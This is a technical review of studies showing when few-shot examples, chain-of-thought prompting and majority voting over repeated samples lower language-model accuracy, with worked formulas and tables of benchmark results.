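Claude's overall score fell, rose and fell again as the number of examples increased. The first fall came from a single task, 267 questions about the surface structure of a titanium alloy. With two examples, Claude got 64 fewer of these right than with none, while its total across all tasks fell by 57. Its accuracy on the task dropped from 51% to 27%, below the 35% that random choice achieved, then rose to 90% with eight examples. GPT-4o went from 60% to 88% on the same task with two examples. An average over many tasks can therefore hide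 large drops and large gains on individual tasks, and the same kind of example can cause either.

Tang and colleagues gave seven models up to 160 examples and asked them to classify software requirements as functional (what the program must do) or non-functional (such as how secure or fast it must be). For each requirement, the researchers picked the examples that shared the most distinctive words with it. On PURE, the larger of their two datasets, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B did best with roughly 5 to 20 examples, then slowly got worse as more were added. DeepSeek-V3 levelled off, Mistral 7B kept improving, and Llama 3.2 3B got worse from the start.

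Their selection method makes the decline harder to interpret. They add the most similar examples first, so each further example is less relevant than the ones before it. A model may do worse with 100 examples than with 20 because there are more examples or because the last 80 are less relevant.

The best number of examples also depends on the labels. When Tang and colleagues relabelled their other dataset, PROMISE, according to a newer industry standard, the models performed best with fewer examples. They suggest that the new labels were closer to what the models had learned in training. But the relabelling also reduced the number of classes from 12 to 9, which may have made the task easier.

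A small number of examples often works well elsewhere too. *TransMode-LLM* (2026), a study of how well models predict people's choice of transport, reports that most models did best with one to five examples and usually beat their zero-shot scores. The comparison with zero-shot prompting favours examples, since it sets the best of several few-shot scores against a single zero-shot score.

### Strong models and reasoning examples

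Recent models seem to gain little from worked examples on mathematics problems, where such examples should be most useful. Cheng and colleagues told every model to reason step by step, with or without examples, so their comparison isolates the effect of the examples. They tried seven ways of choosing eight examples. On GSM8K, the few improvements for Qwen2.5 models were around 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. On the harder MATH problems, nearly all the few-shot prompts did worse than the prompt without examples.

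Three weaker models, Llama 3.2 1B and the older Llama 2 7B and Qwen 7B, did improve significantly when they had examples to follow. The researchers suggest that newer models have already learned the reasoning these examples demonstrate in training.

The standard examples may have been too easy for strong models. To check this, Cheng and colleagues replaced them with solutions written by Qwen2.5-Max and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The new examples generally worked better than the standard ones. They also beat the zero-shot prompt in one case, Qwen2.5-72B on MATH with six examples, but mostly they made little difference.

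Answer-only examples can also lower accuracy on such problems by discouraging models from reasoning unprompted. In *DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, three answer-only examples lowered scores in mathematics and science, probably for this reason, but helped most models with question answering and summaries.

In its 2025 paper introducing the reasoning model R1, DeepSeek reported that few-shot prompting consistently degraded the model's performance, and advised users to describe the problem and the output format without examples. *Absurd World* (2026), which sets reasoning problems in worlds with strange rules, partly supports this finding. A newer version of R1 solved all of the problems without examples and between 88% and 98% with examples, depending on the rules. Most ordinary models also lost accuracy, and Claude 3.5 Haiku fell from 89% to 67% under one set of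 rules.

The warning doesn't hold for every task. Zhou, Tie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios*, tested models on household tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation. Removing the examples lowered R1's success rate from 84% to 64%, that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in reasoning mode from 89% to 71%, and GPT-4o's from 89% to 5%. There were only 55 tasks, so R1's loss amounts to 11 tasks, but GPT-4o went from 49 successes to 3. The examples probably showed the models what form of command the simulator accepts, which is hard to guess.

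Results on the study's other two tasks were mixed. Without examples, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did 7 points better at online shopping and R1 did 9 points worse, while neither changed much on HotpotQA questions. These models date from 2025, and newer reasoning models may need examples less often.

Examples still help with judgments that are hard to put into words. In *TextReasoningBench* (2026), four examples raised Qwen3-8B's direct-answer score by 10.3 points on a sarcasm test but lowered it slightly on a test of sorting questions by type.

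### Examples that don't match the questions

On one account of few-shot prompting, the examples help the model identify its task. If so, a model that already recognises the task should gain little from them and lose nothing. Accuracy would fall only if the examples suggested a different task or a different mix of answers.

Label frequencies show how this could happen. Suppose one appeal in ten succeeds, and a judgment contains a phrase that is three times as common in successful appeals as in failed ones. The odds of success are

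(1 : 9) × 3 = 3 : 9

or 25%, so the best guess is that the appeal failed. If half of the examples in the prompt are successful appeals and the model takes that share as typical, the odds become

(1 : 1) × 3 = 3 : 1

or 75%, and the model guesses that the appeal succeeded. It has read the judgment in the same way both times.

Something similar may have happened in *Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text* (2026). Examples lowered performance in 12 of 21 combinations of model and task. The largest loss, 26 points for Qwen 3 235B, was in predicting court case outcomes, some of which are much more common than others. One proposed explanation is that examples of rare outcomes distorted the models' estimates of how common each outcome was.

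The clearest evidence on mismatch comes from models whose training data is fully known. Yin and Wang (2025), in *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?*, trained small language models from scratch on chains of letters with number values. Fixed rules link neighbouring letters: for example, B is always A plus 1, and C is always B plus 2. The training texts contained only short pieces of a chain, mixed with irrelevant letters. In the test, the models had to write out a whole chain, sometimes after seeing it worked through with other numbers. Leaving out some filler text, a prompt with one example looks like this:

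> C=?: A=100, B=101, C=103
>
> C=?: A=105,

The correct continuation is B=106, C=108. Without an example, the models could calculate each value but couldn't determine which letters to write in which order, so they rarely completed a chain. One example showed the order, and accuracy rose sharply. In several set-ups, accuracy then fell with two, three or four examples.

Yin and Wang argue that further examples only repeat an order the model already has, while each additional complete chain makes the prompt less like the fragments in the training texts. To test this, they varied the length of the chains. The decline in accuracy disappeared when the chains were about as long as the training fragments, and became clearer as the difference in length grew. This supports their explanation but doesn't quite isolate it, because shorter chains also shorten the prompt.

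### Copying surface features

A model may also pick up a shortcut that happens to work in the examples. *Can Small Language Models Be Fine-Tuned to Reliably Reason about Cardinal Directions?* (2026) describes a prompt with 16 examples that all followed one sentence template. Most of the test questions used templates that reversed the spatial relation, but the model still applied the pattern from the examples, and accuracy fell from 7.35% to 3.75%. Both scores are below the 12.5% expected from guessing among eight compass directions, so the result is better evidence of what the model copied than of how much ability it lost. In other experiments in the study, 16 examples raised accuracy by teaching the model to answer with a single lower-case word.

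How much of an example a model uses seems to vary with the task and the model. On mathematics problems, Cheng and colleagues replaced half of the tokens in the examples with "XXX", and accuracy mostly held up, especially for Qwen2.5-72B. They conclude that strong models largely ignore the examples, but their error counts suggest that the examples did affect the answers, at least for Llama 3.1 8B, without improving them overall. That model made almost the same number of mistakes on GSM8K with eight examples as with none, but it got only 91 questions wrong both times. It got another 92 wrong only without examples, and 91 only with them.

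Alfageeh and colleagues cut prompts to their smallest sufficient part for a task that depends on format. Notes on how one example related to the next were the easiest part to remove, while the short identifiers that organise each example were kept more often. Larger models needed less of the prompt. With greedy decoding, Llama 3.3 70B could do without 87% of the characters and Llama 3.1 8B without 48%.

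Which parts of a prompt were sufficient also depended on the model. The prompt that Gemma 2 9B had reduced worked on all five other models, with an average accuracy of 97%, while the prompt that Qwen2.5 32B had reduced worked on no other model. Since the deletions left the output unchanged, they don't show that the removed text was lowering accuracy.

### Longer prompts

More examples make a prompt longer, and models can miss information in a long prompt. This probably explains some of the accuracy losses in small models. With more than 20 examples, Llama 3.2 3B either labelled every requirement as functional or assigned labels at random. When Tang and colleagues gave it more than two classes to choose from, it often assigned several classes to one requirement, and it performed much worse with more than 80 examples.

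Length can't explain losses that appear immediately, such as the 18 points Llama 4 Scout lost after a single news article. Dwivedi and Soni suggest that eight articles exceeded what Llama 3.1 8B could handle, but the model accepts 128,000 tokens and did best with 10 to 20 examples in Tang and colleagues' tests. Lai and colleagues found that Janus-Pro 7B gave no valid answers with eight examples but scored 40%, its best result, with sixteen. If length alone had caused the failure, sixteen examples should have been at least as bad.

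### Replacing the model's own method

Examples might also lead a model away from its own good method. This would explain why strong models lose more accuracy than weak ones, which have no better method to abandon. It would also explain why example solutions written by R1 and Qwen2.5-Max lowered accuracy less than the standard examples, which are simpler. Cheng and colleagues saw signs of this in Ministral 8B, which seemed to imitate the simplified reasoning in its examples.

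However, there is little direct evidence. Dwivedi and Soni propose that one or two examples made Llama 3.3 70B deliberate instead of recognising the topic at once, but its replies were at most 20 tokens long, which left little room for deliberation. A better test would compare examples that use the model's own method with examples that use a different one, keeping the questions, format and length the same.

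## When step-by-step reasoning lowers accuracy

Chain-of-thought prompting helps most when the answer depends on a calculation or a series of logical steps. *To CoT or not to CoT?* surveys 110 papers with 1,218 comparisons between chain-of-thought and direct answers. The average gain was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or tracking which object is where), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with chain-of-thought and 56.1 without.

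The researchers' own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets produced similar results. Chain-of-thought raised scores by as much as 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, but made little or no difference on questions about everyday knowledge or reading comprehension. On MMLU, as much as 95% of the total gain came from questions where the question or the model's reply contained an equals sign.

Written steps seem to help mainly because they let a model carry out a calculation piece by piece. The researchers separated planning (turning a question into equations or formal statements) from execution (working those out), and much of the gain came from execution. Models did better still when they wrote only the plan and a separate program worked out the result. Many everyday questions have no intermediate results to write down, so written steps add little to offset any harm they do to the score.

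### Higher averages and less consistent answers

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, asked eight models each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond 25 times per prompt. One prompt ended with "Think step by step", and another told the model to give only the answer. Chain-of-thought prompting raised the average accuracy of each of the five non-reasoning models, by between 4.4 points (GPT-4o-mini, not statistically significant) and 13.5 points (Gemini 2.0 Flash).

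The results were different for the share of questions that a model got right all 25 times. This share rose by 10.1 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and did not change significantly for GPT-4o. It fell significantly for the other three models, including by 17.2 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Reasoning can raise average accuracy while lowering consistency, because occasional errors add up over repeated attempts, as they did with reworded questions. For example, it might improve results on hard questions enough to raise the average, but introduce a 5% error rate on easy ones. The chance of getting 25 correct answers in a row on easy questions would then be only 28%. One likely reason for the inconsistency is that a reply with reasoning contains hundreds of sampled tokens, any of which can lead the model toward a wrong answer, while a direct answer contains only a few.

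The three reasoning models gained little from the extra instruction. Average accuracy rose by 2.9 points for o3-mini and 3.1 for o4-mini, but fell by 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The share of questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly all 25 times fell by 13.1 points. The reasoning models took 20% to 80% longer to reply. The other models took 35% to 600% longer, but this added only 5 to 15 seconds because their original response times were much shorter.

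### Tasks where people do worse when they think in words

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, looked for harm in tasks where psychologists had found that people do worse if they put their thoughts into words. They expected models to have the same difficulty when its cause lay in language or in the task itself. They did not expect it when the cause was a human limitation, such as a small working memory. Three tasks fell into the first group:

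- **Letter strings.** The model saw 15 strings that followed hidden rules about which letter can come next, and then had to say whether a new string followed them too. Half of the 4,400 test strings did. The others had one wrong letter.
- **Faces.** The model saw a photograph-like image of a face and had to pick the same person out of five candidates. All of them matched the same description of age, hair, eye colour and so on, so words were of little use in telling them apart.
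- **Vehicles.** The model had to learn which of two labels belonged to each of ten vehicles. It went through the list up to 15 times and learned after every guess whether it was right. One feature predicted the label for 80% of the vehicles, and each vehicle also had its own colour.

| Model | Strings, direct | Strings, chain-of-thought | Faces, direct | Faces, chain-of-thought | Passes to learn vehicles, direct | Passes, chain-of-thought |
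|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% | 64.4% | 64.0% | 51.2% | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% | 62.7% | 44.0% | 29.6% | 2.4 | 5.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% | 67.7% | 97.8% | 94.8% | 2.3 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0% | 62.0% | 66.0% | 54.6% | not tested | not tested |

Accuracy fell in almost every comparison, usually by a large amount. The study's best-known figure, a drop of 36.3 points on the letter strings, compares GPT-4o answering directly with a different model, the early reasoning model o1-preview. The largest drop for a single model in the main comparison was 23.1 points, for GPT-4o.

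The vehicle results show most clearly how chain-of-thought lowered accuracy. GPT-4o's prompt contained every earlier guess and its outcome, so after one pass it included all the answers. When GPT-4o answered directly, it usually got every vehicle right by the second or third pass, but with chain-of-thought it stayed at about eight out of ten, the score it would get by following the 80% rule and ignoring the exceptions.

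In the other three tasks, reasoning did not affect models the way it affects people. People become worse at spotting a contradiction between two statements after they explain how both could be true. Most models were close to guessing on this task when they answered directly, so reasoning could not lower their accuracy much, and chain-of-thought raised GPT-4o's accuracy on one set of statements from 53.2% to 93.9%. People also judge the tilt of a water glass better by imagining the movement than by reasoning about it. Models have no experience of movement to draw on, and reasoning made no significant difference to their accuracy. In the last task, people choose worse flats when they deliberate over a long list of features that they can't fully remember. A model has the whole list in its prompt, and chain-of-thought raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on the easiest choices from 81% to 95%.

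These explanations are plausible, but Liu and colleagues tried many variations of the last three tasks and acknowledge that a different set-up might have produced the human pattern. Reasoning also lowered some scores. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best model at spotting contradictions without reasoning, fell from 73.2% to 68.2% with it. The 2024 preprint reports no negative effects in these tasks, but the abstract of the 2025 conference version calls the effects mixed, which fits the numbers better.

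### Rules that a model must find in examples

The letter strings belong to a wider class of tasks in which the prompt contains examples of a hidden rule. *The Curse of CoT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on nine such datasets. The tasks included working out how one grid of symbols turned into another, translating into an invented language, and transforming lists of numbers. Direct answers beat chain-of-thought by 5.1 points on average. On two datasets, the gap widened as the number of examples increased from 3 to 15.

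Direct answers had the greatest advantage on the grids and other symbolic puzzles, which seems to contradict the large gains from step-by-step reasoning that *To CoT or not to CoT?* reports on symbolic tasks. The results probably differ because a model solving a word problem already has the rules of arithmetic and only has to apply them, whereas in these puzzles it has to discover the rule first. On two datasets, Zheng and colleagues separately tested whether models could state the rule and whether they could apply the correct rule when given it. Models did consistently worse at stating the rule.

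Early reasoning models had the same problem. On three of the datasets, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 26.8%, compared with 26.5% for DeepSeek-V3 and 28.4% for Gemini 1.5 Pro when both answered directly. Two other reasoning models, o1-mini and QwQ-32B, scored 18.7% and 13.5%. The reasoning models generated about 40 times as many tokens as the models answering directly.

### Clinical text

*Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compared asking models for only the answer with asking them to reason step by step. The study tested 95 models on 87 tasks in nine languages, using text from health records, case reports and online consultations. The tasks included diagnosis, finding medical terms in a text and answering questions.

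Chain-of-thought prompting lowered the average score of 82 models. The losses were small among the best models, at 1.6 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.1 for DeepSeek-R1 and 3.5 for GPT-4o. Weaker models tended to lose more, and none of the 13 models that improved gained more than 2.2 points. Rewording both prompts did not change the direction of the effect in the four models retested.

Reasoning itself may not have caused the losses. DeepSeek-R1 reasons before it answers under either prompt. The researchers also tested six Qwen3 models with thinking mode on and off. When the prompt asked only for the answer, all six scored between 1.7 and 6.1 points higher with thinking on. With thinking still on, telling them to write out the steps lowered all six scores. Qwen3-32B lost about 6.5 points from this instruction whether thinking was on or off. These models therefore seem to have handled clinical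 text better when they reasoned before the reply, but worse when they had to write the reasoning in the reply.

Answer format may explain part of the drop in accuracy. The researchers limited one later analysis to models with more than 90% valid replies, which suggests that some models often gave unusable replies under the chain-of-thought prompt. They scored other tasks by how many words the answer shared with a reference answer, and a model may well phrase its answer differently after writing out long reasoning, which could lower its score.

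The reasoning also contained mistakes. When Wu, Xie and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 check it on three difficult tasks, o3 flagged claims supported by neither the record nor medical knowledge in 7.7% of GPT-4o's replies and in 23% to 28% of replies from three other models. A clinician who reviewed a sample agreed with 97% of the flags and noticed cases where a model had treated a patient's past illness as current.

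### Overriding a correct first judgement

One explanation for such losses is that a model would have answered correctly at once, but then writes its way to a different answer. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, report results that seem to show this. They gave MedGemma 4B, a small medical model from Google, 4,183 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. Its accuracy was 47.6% with direct answers and 41.9% with chain-of-thought:

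| | Chain-of-thought right | Chain-of-thought wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Direct answer right** | 1,511 | 750 |
| **Direct answer wrong** | 512 | 1,410 |

Chain-of-thought prompting turned 750 correct answers wrong and 512 wrong answers correct. The net loss of 238 questions is far too large to be due to chance. In one case, the model named colchicine as a treatment for acute gout, then discussed side effects and answered allopurinol, which is the wrong drug during an attack.

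The scoring method makes these results hard to interpret. The researchers stopped every reply after 256 tokens and took the first valid letter in it as the answer. One of the failures they print goes through the options in order, starting with "A) Tuberculosis", which it notes is rare in children, and breaks off before concluding. The program recorded the answer as A. Sadanandan and Behzadan point out that the program found no answer in only 2.1% of chain-of-thought replies, but that figure leaves out replies like this one, where the program did find a letter. The share of A answers also rose from 45.9% to 52.3% with chain-of-thought, although A was correct for only 32.2% of the questions. Some of the 750 losses may therefore be unfinished replies rather than cases where the model switched to a wrong answer.

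In the same study, however, chain-of-thought raised accuracy from 35.7% to 40.8% when the prompt included three solved examples. The examples had lowered the accuracy of direct answers, and reasoning may have made up for some of that loss.

Zheng and colleagues offer better evidence that unspoken judgement can be more reliable than stated reasoning. On one of their datasets, models both stated the correct rule and applied it correctly only 5.3% of the time, but 16.7% of their chain-of-thought answers were right, so many correct answers followed a wrong explanation. The researchers then took the questions that chain-of-thought got right and checked whether stating the rule or answering directly also worked. Cases where only the direct answer worked were 3.6 times as common as cases where only stating the rule worked on one dataset, and 7.5 times as common on another. This fits the idea that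 the model recognises the pattern without being able to describe it, and that a wrong description sometimes leads it to the wrong answer.

A newer test gives a mixed picture. Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026), in *SyntaxBench*, asked Qwen3.6-27B whether 800 words and random strings were palindromes, which read the same in both directions:

| Examples in the prompt | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
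| 0 | 91.9% | 95.5% |
| 1 | 89.9% | 81.9% |
| 4 | 95.2% | 88.6% |

With four examples in the prompt, thinking lowered the share of palindromes the model recognised from 91% to 77%. Every reply was readable, so the drop isn't a scoring error. Thinking helped when there were no examples, so it doesn't simply override correct judgements about palindromes. Something about combining examples with thinking caused the loss. Gemma 4 31B, the other model tested in both modes, did about equally well on this task with and without thinking.

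Reasoning can also leave the answer unchanged. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) cites experiments from 2023 in which researchers cut off a model's reasoning partway and made it answer immediately. The answer often stayed the same, especially with larger models. In those cases, the answer was apparently fixed early, and the rest of the reasoning neither raised nor lowered accuracy.

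### Distance between the examples and the answer

In a few-shot prompt, a direct answer comes right after the examples and the question. Chain-of-thought puts several hundred tokens of reasoning before the answer, which might weaken the influence of the examples.

Zheng and colleagues tested this by replacing the reasoning with irrelevant text. Before answering, models had to recite one to eight of Shakespeare's sonnets or count down from a number between 50 and 400. Accuracy generally fell as the filler got longer. The exception was a dataset on which models often refused to count down from the larger numbers, so they produced less filler than intended.

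In a second experiment, the researchers kept the model's written reasoning but moved it before the examples, then asked for a direct answer. The model still had the reasoning available, but it no longer separated the examples from the answer. Accuracy was much higher than with ordinary chain-of-thought.

Distance from the examples can explain only part of the loss, though. On two datasets, models did better after reciting filler than after reasoning, even when the filler was longer, so the content of the reasoning must have done some harm itself. Reasoning placed before the examples added no distance, but it still gave worse results than no reasoning. The explanation also can't apply to zero-shot prompts, such as those in the clinical study, because they contain no examples.

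### Errors that accumulate over steps

A chain of reasoning is only as good as its steps, and more steps mean more chances to go wrong. On the other hand, splitting a problem into more steps makes each one easier. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, describe this trade-off with a simple model. A problem consists of T operations, such as additions, and the language model solves it in N steps. At each step it can make two kinds of mistake. It can misidentify what to work out next, with probability σ, or it can get the calculation wrong. Each step contains T/N operations, and the model can handle at most M operations at once, so they set the probability of a wrong calculation at T/(NM). If every step has to be right, the accuracy is

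A(N) = α × [(1 − σ)(1 − T/(NM))]ᴺ

where α is a constant that doesn't depend on the number of steps.

As a simplified illustration, let α = 1, σ = 0.02 and T/M = 0.8, so that the formula becomes

success = [0.98 × (1 − 0.8/N)]ᴺ

These values are invented. The table shows the effect of the two kinds of mistake separately:

| Steps | Every calculation right | Every step correctly identified | Success |
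|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 98% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 96% | 35% |
| 4 | 41% | 92% | 38% |
| 5 | 42% | 90% | 38% |
| 10 | 43% | 82% | 35% |
| 20 | 44% | 67% | 30% |

Splitting the problem into a few steps helps a great deal because solving it in a single step is too hard. After that, splitting it further barely raises the chance of getting every calculation right, which can never exceed about 45%, while each added step carries another 2% risk of losing track of the reasoning. The overall success rate therefore peaks at four or five steps and then declines.

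The best number of steps depends on the problem and the model. If the model can handle twice as much per step, so that T/M is 0.4, success peaks at 61% with two or three steps. If instead the problem has twice as many operations, and the risk of misidentifying a step also doubles, success peaks at only 12%, with seven steps. Wu, Wang and colleagues prove that, in their formula, harder problems need more steps and stronger models need fewer.

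The formula also shows how reasoning can lower accuracy on an easy question. With T/M = 0.05, a direct answer is correct 93% of the time, but accuracy falls to 91% with two steps and 78% with ten, because the question is too easy to need splitting.

The weakest assumption is that one mistake ruins the answer. Reasoning models often check and correct their work, which should make the decline in accuracy less steep. Wu, Wang and colleagues treat checking as another way of dividing up a problem, so their formula has no separate term for recovering from an error.

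Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, reach a similar conclusion by a different route. They treat answering a question as choosing among K possible answers. The more answers there are, the more alike the questions that lead to different answers, and the easier it is to confuse them. On their analysis, the error of a direct answer grows in proportion to

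K^(2/d)

where d is the number of dimensions in which questions can vary. If the model instead makes n smaller choices with m options each, so that mⁿ = K, the errors add up to at most

n × m^(2/d)

on the same scale. Take d = 4, which turns the exponent into a square root. With 256 possible answers, the direct error is 16 units. Two choices among 16 options reduce it to 8, and so do four choices among 4 options, but eight choices between 2 options raise it again to 11.3. With only 4 possible answers, the direct error is 2 units and two choices between 2 options give 2.8, so reasoning can only hurt.

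This fits many of the losses above, since the letter-string and vehicle tasks had two possible answers and the face task had five. But the number of answers can't be the only factor, because chain-of-thought raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 40 points on judging whether two statements contradict each other, which also has two possible answers. Nadgir and colleagues also dispute that hard problems are necessarily the ones that need long reasoning. In their analysis, the maximum gain from reasoning depends on the number of possible answers and on d, not on the number of steps.

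### Tests of the best reasoning length

Both theories predict that accuracy should rise and then fall as the reasoning gets longer. The cleanest test comes from models that Wu, Wang and colleagues trained to add up rows of numbers. The researchers could set how many additions the model did in each step. On problems with 24 additions, accuracy was 96% with 5 steps, 94% with 8, 89% with 12 and 68% with 24. The problems were equally hard at every length, so the extra steps must have caused the decline. After further training with rewards for correct answers, the model used 5 steps almost every time. However, these models were tiny and did only addition.

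The researchers then tested ordinary language models. They gave Qwen2.5 models of different sizes 30 hard competition problems each and collected 60 solutions per problem, varying the length as much as possible. The smallest model (1.5 billion parameters) was most accurate with 14 steps, and the largest (72 billion) with 4. For the largest model, accuracy was up to 40 percentage points higher at the best length than at the longest. This gap probably overestimates the true difference, because the researchers used the same solutions to choose the best length and to measure its accuracy. With so few solutions at each length, the highest score was likely due partly to chance.

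*Critical Thinking* (Lee, Rush and Vafa, 2025) tested 15 models on ten tasks and found that accuracy peaked at a certain length of reasoning, then fell as the reasoning got longer. Each task could be solved by a simple machine that moves between a fixed set of states. For example, to decide whether 00110 contains an even number of 1s, the machine needs two states, "even" and "odd", and makes five moves, one for each digit. The best length of reasoning correlated strongly with the number of moves (0.80 on average) but only weakly with the number of states (0.23). Models therefore seem to use written reasoning mostly to keep track of where they are in a sequence.

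Lee and colleagues recorded the lengths that the models produced on their own rather than setting them, so hard questions may have caused both the long reasoning and the wrong answers. Suppose a model writes 200 tokens on easy questions and gets 95% right, and writes 800 on hard questions and gets 50% right. Its long answers are much less accurate, but making it write less on the hard questions could easily lower its score further. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) reports that wrong answers are significantly longer than right ones, but we would expect that even if length did no harm.

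Comparing several answers to the same question removes this problem because it holds difficulty constant. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports this comparison for reasoning models. On mathematics benchmarks, the shortest answer to each question was right more often than a randomly chosen one, by 2.2 to 15.7 points on average. The longest was right less often, by 5.4 to 18.8 points on average across all benchmarks. The researchers excluded answers that hit the token limit, so cut-off answers don't explain the difference. *Re²* (2026) reports the same pattern for both easy and hard problems, using 128 answers per problem.

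In a related check on clinical text, Wu, Xie and colleagues sorted questions by the length of the model's reasoning and compared chain-of-thought with direct answers to the same questions. Direct answers were somewhat worse on questions that drew longer reasoning, which suggests that those questions were harder. But the loss from chain-of-thought also grew with reasoning length, from roughly 5% of the direct score to 15% for GPT-4o.

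Even these comparisons can't show that length causes errors. A model that makes a mistake may write more because it runs into contradictions and starts again. The extra length would then be a result of the mistake, and stopping the model earlier would only give a wrong answer sooner. An experiment in *Re²* supports this explanation to some extent. *Re²* kept the first 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the text of wrong answers and had the model continue from there. The more of the wrong answer it kept, the less likely the model was to recover. This suggests that early mistakes do carry forward, as the formula assumes. But the experiment varied the amount of wrong reasoning the model had to build on, not the length of sound reasoning.

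Some long reasoning only wastes tokens. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* cites a study of early reasoning models on simple arithmetic. When these models answered correctly, they had usually reached the answer in their first attempt, and later attempts used about 40% of the tokens without changing it.

Length can help identify wrong answers even if it doesn't cause the errors. Lee and colleagues predicted the best length for new problems from the number of moves and states, then discarded answers of other lengths. This raised accuracy from 83.8% to 87.5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 94.3% to 97.0% for DeepSeek-R1. The method needs only a reliable link between length and error, so its success doesn't show whether length causes errors or errors cause length.

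## When voting over repeated answers lowers accuracy

Self-consistency samples a model repeatedly and returns its most common answer. Qiu, Artola Velasco and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Strategic Self-Consistency*, describe the vote as an estimate of the model's most likely answer. More samples make that estimate more reliable, but the most likely answer can still be wrong. A large vote will almost always be right on a question that the model answers correctly 60% of the time. But if the model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time, the vote will almost always be wrong, even though a single sample could be right up to 40% of the time.

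### Two possible answers

Suppose a question has only two possible answers, and each sample is correct with probability p, independently of the others. If the number of votes K is odd, there are no ties, and the correct answer wins if it gets at least m = (K + 1)/2 votes.

Now add two more votes. They can change the result only if the first K votes split m to m − 1 and both new votes go to the losing side. There are two ways for this to happen:

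- The wrong answer leads by one vote and both new votes are correct. The probability is C(K, m) × pᵐ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵐ × p².
- The right answer leads by one vote and both new votes are wrong. The probability is C(K, m) × pᵐ(1 − p)ᵐ⁻¹ × (1 − p)².

C(K, m) is the number of ways to choose which m of the K votes went to the leading answer. Subtracting the second probability from the first gives the effect of the two extra votes:

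change in accuracy = C(K, m) × (p(1 − p))ᵐ × (2p − 1)

Only the last factor can be negative, so each extra pair of votes raises accuracy if p is above one half and lowers it if p is below one half. In yes-or-no detection, voting likewise makes a model that usually misses a certain case miss it more often.

### Easy and hard questions in one test

A test usually contains questions of both kinds. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?*, showed that its average score can then rise and fall as the number of votes grows. Suppose that p is 0.9 for half of the questions and 0.4 for the other half:

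| Votes | Easy questions | Hard questions | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 40.0% | 65.0% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 35.2% | 66.2% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 31.7% | 65.4% |
| 7 | 99.7% | 29.0% | 64.4% |
| Very many | 100% | 0% | 50% |

Going from one vote to three raises accuracy by 7.2 points on the easy questions and lowers it by 4.8 on the hard ones. Going from three to five raises it by 1.9 points on the easy questions and lowers it by 3.5 on the hard ones. The gain shrinks faster than the loss because voting soon corrects almost all the errors on the easy questions, while many correct answers on the hard ones can still be outvoted. In the formula, p(1 − p) is 0.09 for the easy questions and 0.24 for the hard ones, so the easy term shrinks much faster as m increases.

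The best number of votes is where the gains and losses balance. Let α be the share of easy questions, p₁ the probability of a correct answer on those, and p₂ the probability on the hard ones. The balance is at

α(2p₁ − 1)(p₁(1 − p₁))ᵐ = (1 − α)(1 − 2p₂)(p₂(1 − p₂))ᵐ

Solving for m and doubling it gives Chen and colleagues' formula for the best number of votes:

K* = 2 × log[α(2p₁ − 1) / ((1 − α)(1 − 2p₂))] / log[p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁))]

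For the test in the table, this is 2 × log 4 / log 2.67, or 2.83. The nearest odd number is 3, which matches the table.

The best number of votes can depend heavily on the mix of questions. In one of Chen and colleagues' simulations, a single answer had a 0.65 probability of being correct on easy questions and 0.4 on hard ones. The best number of votes was 1 when 40% of the questions were easy, 15 when half were, and 30 when 60% were.

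Their paper also contains a theorem about the shape of the curve, but some of its printed conditions are the wrong way round. By those conditions, accuracy in the table should rise with every extra vote. The proof assumes that p₁(1 − p₁) is larger than p₂(1 − p₂) whenever p₁ + p₂ is above 1, when it is in fact smaller. The derivation above gives these results instead, for p₁ above one half and p₂ below it:

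- If p₁ + p₂ is above 1, accuracy rises and then falls, provided that going from one vote to three helps. Otherwise it falls throughout.
- If p₁ + p₂ is below 1, accuracy falls and then rises, provided that going from one vote to three hurts. Otherwise it rises throughout.

Their simulations agree with the derivation. If p is 0.65 for 40% of the questions and 0.1 for the rest, accuracy falls from 32.0% with one vote to 30.4% with three, then rises to 31.1% with five and 32.2% with seven, and tends to 40% as more votes are added. An evaluator who tried only three votes would wrongly conclude that voting can't help on this test.

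Chen and colleagues also found that accuracy rose and then fell as votes grew larger when a real model, GPT-3.5, fact-checked 500 claims. They collected 400 answers to each claim and simulated votes of different sizes by drawing from those answers. Accuracy followed the same pattern when the model first reviewed its answers and discarded those it judged wrong.

### More than two possible answers

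With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half of the votes if it gets more than any single wrong answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, points out that voting can work even if the model is right only 30% of the time, as long as its wrong answers are spread across many options.

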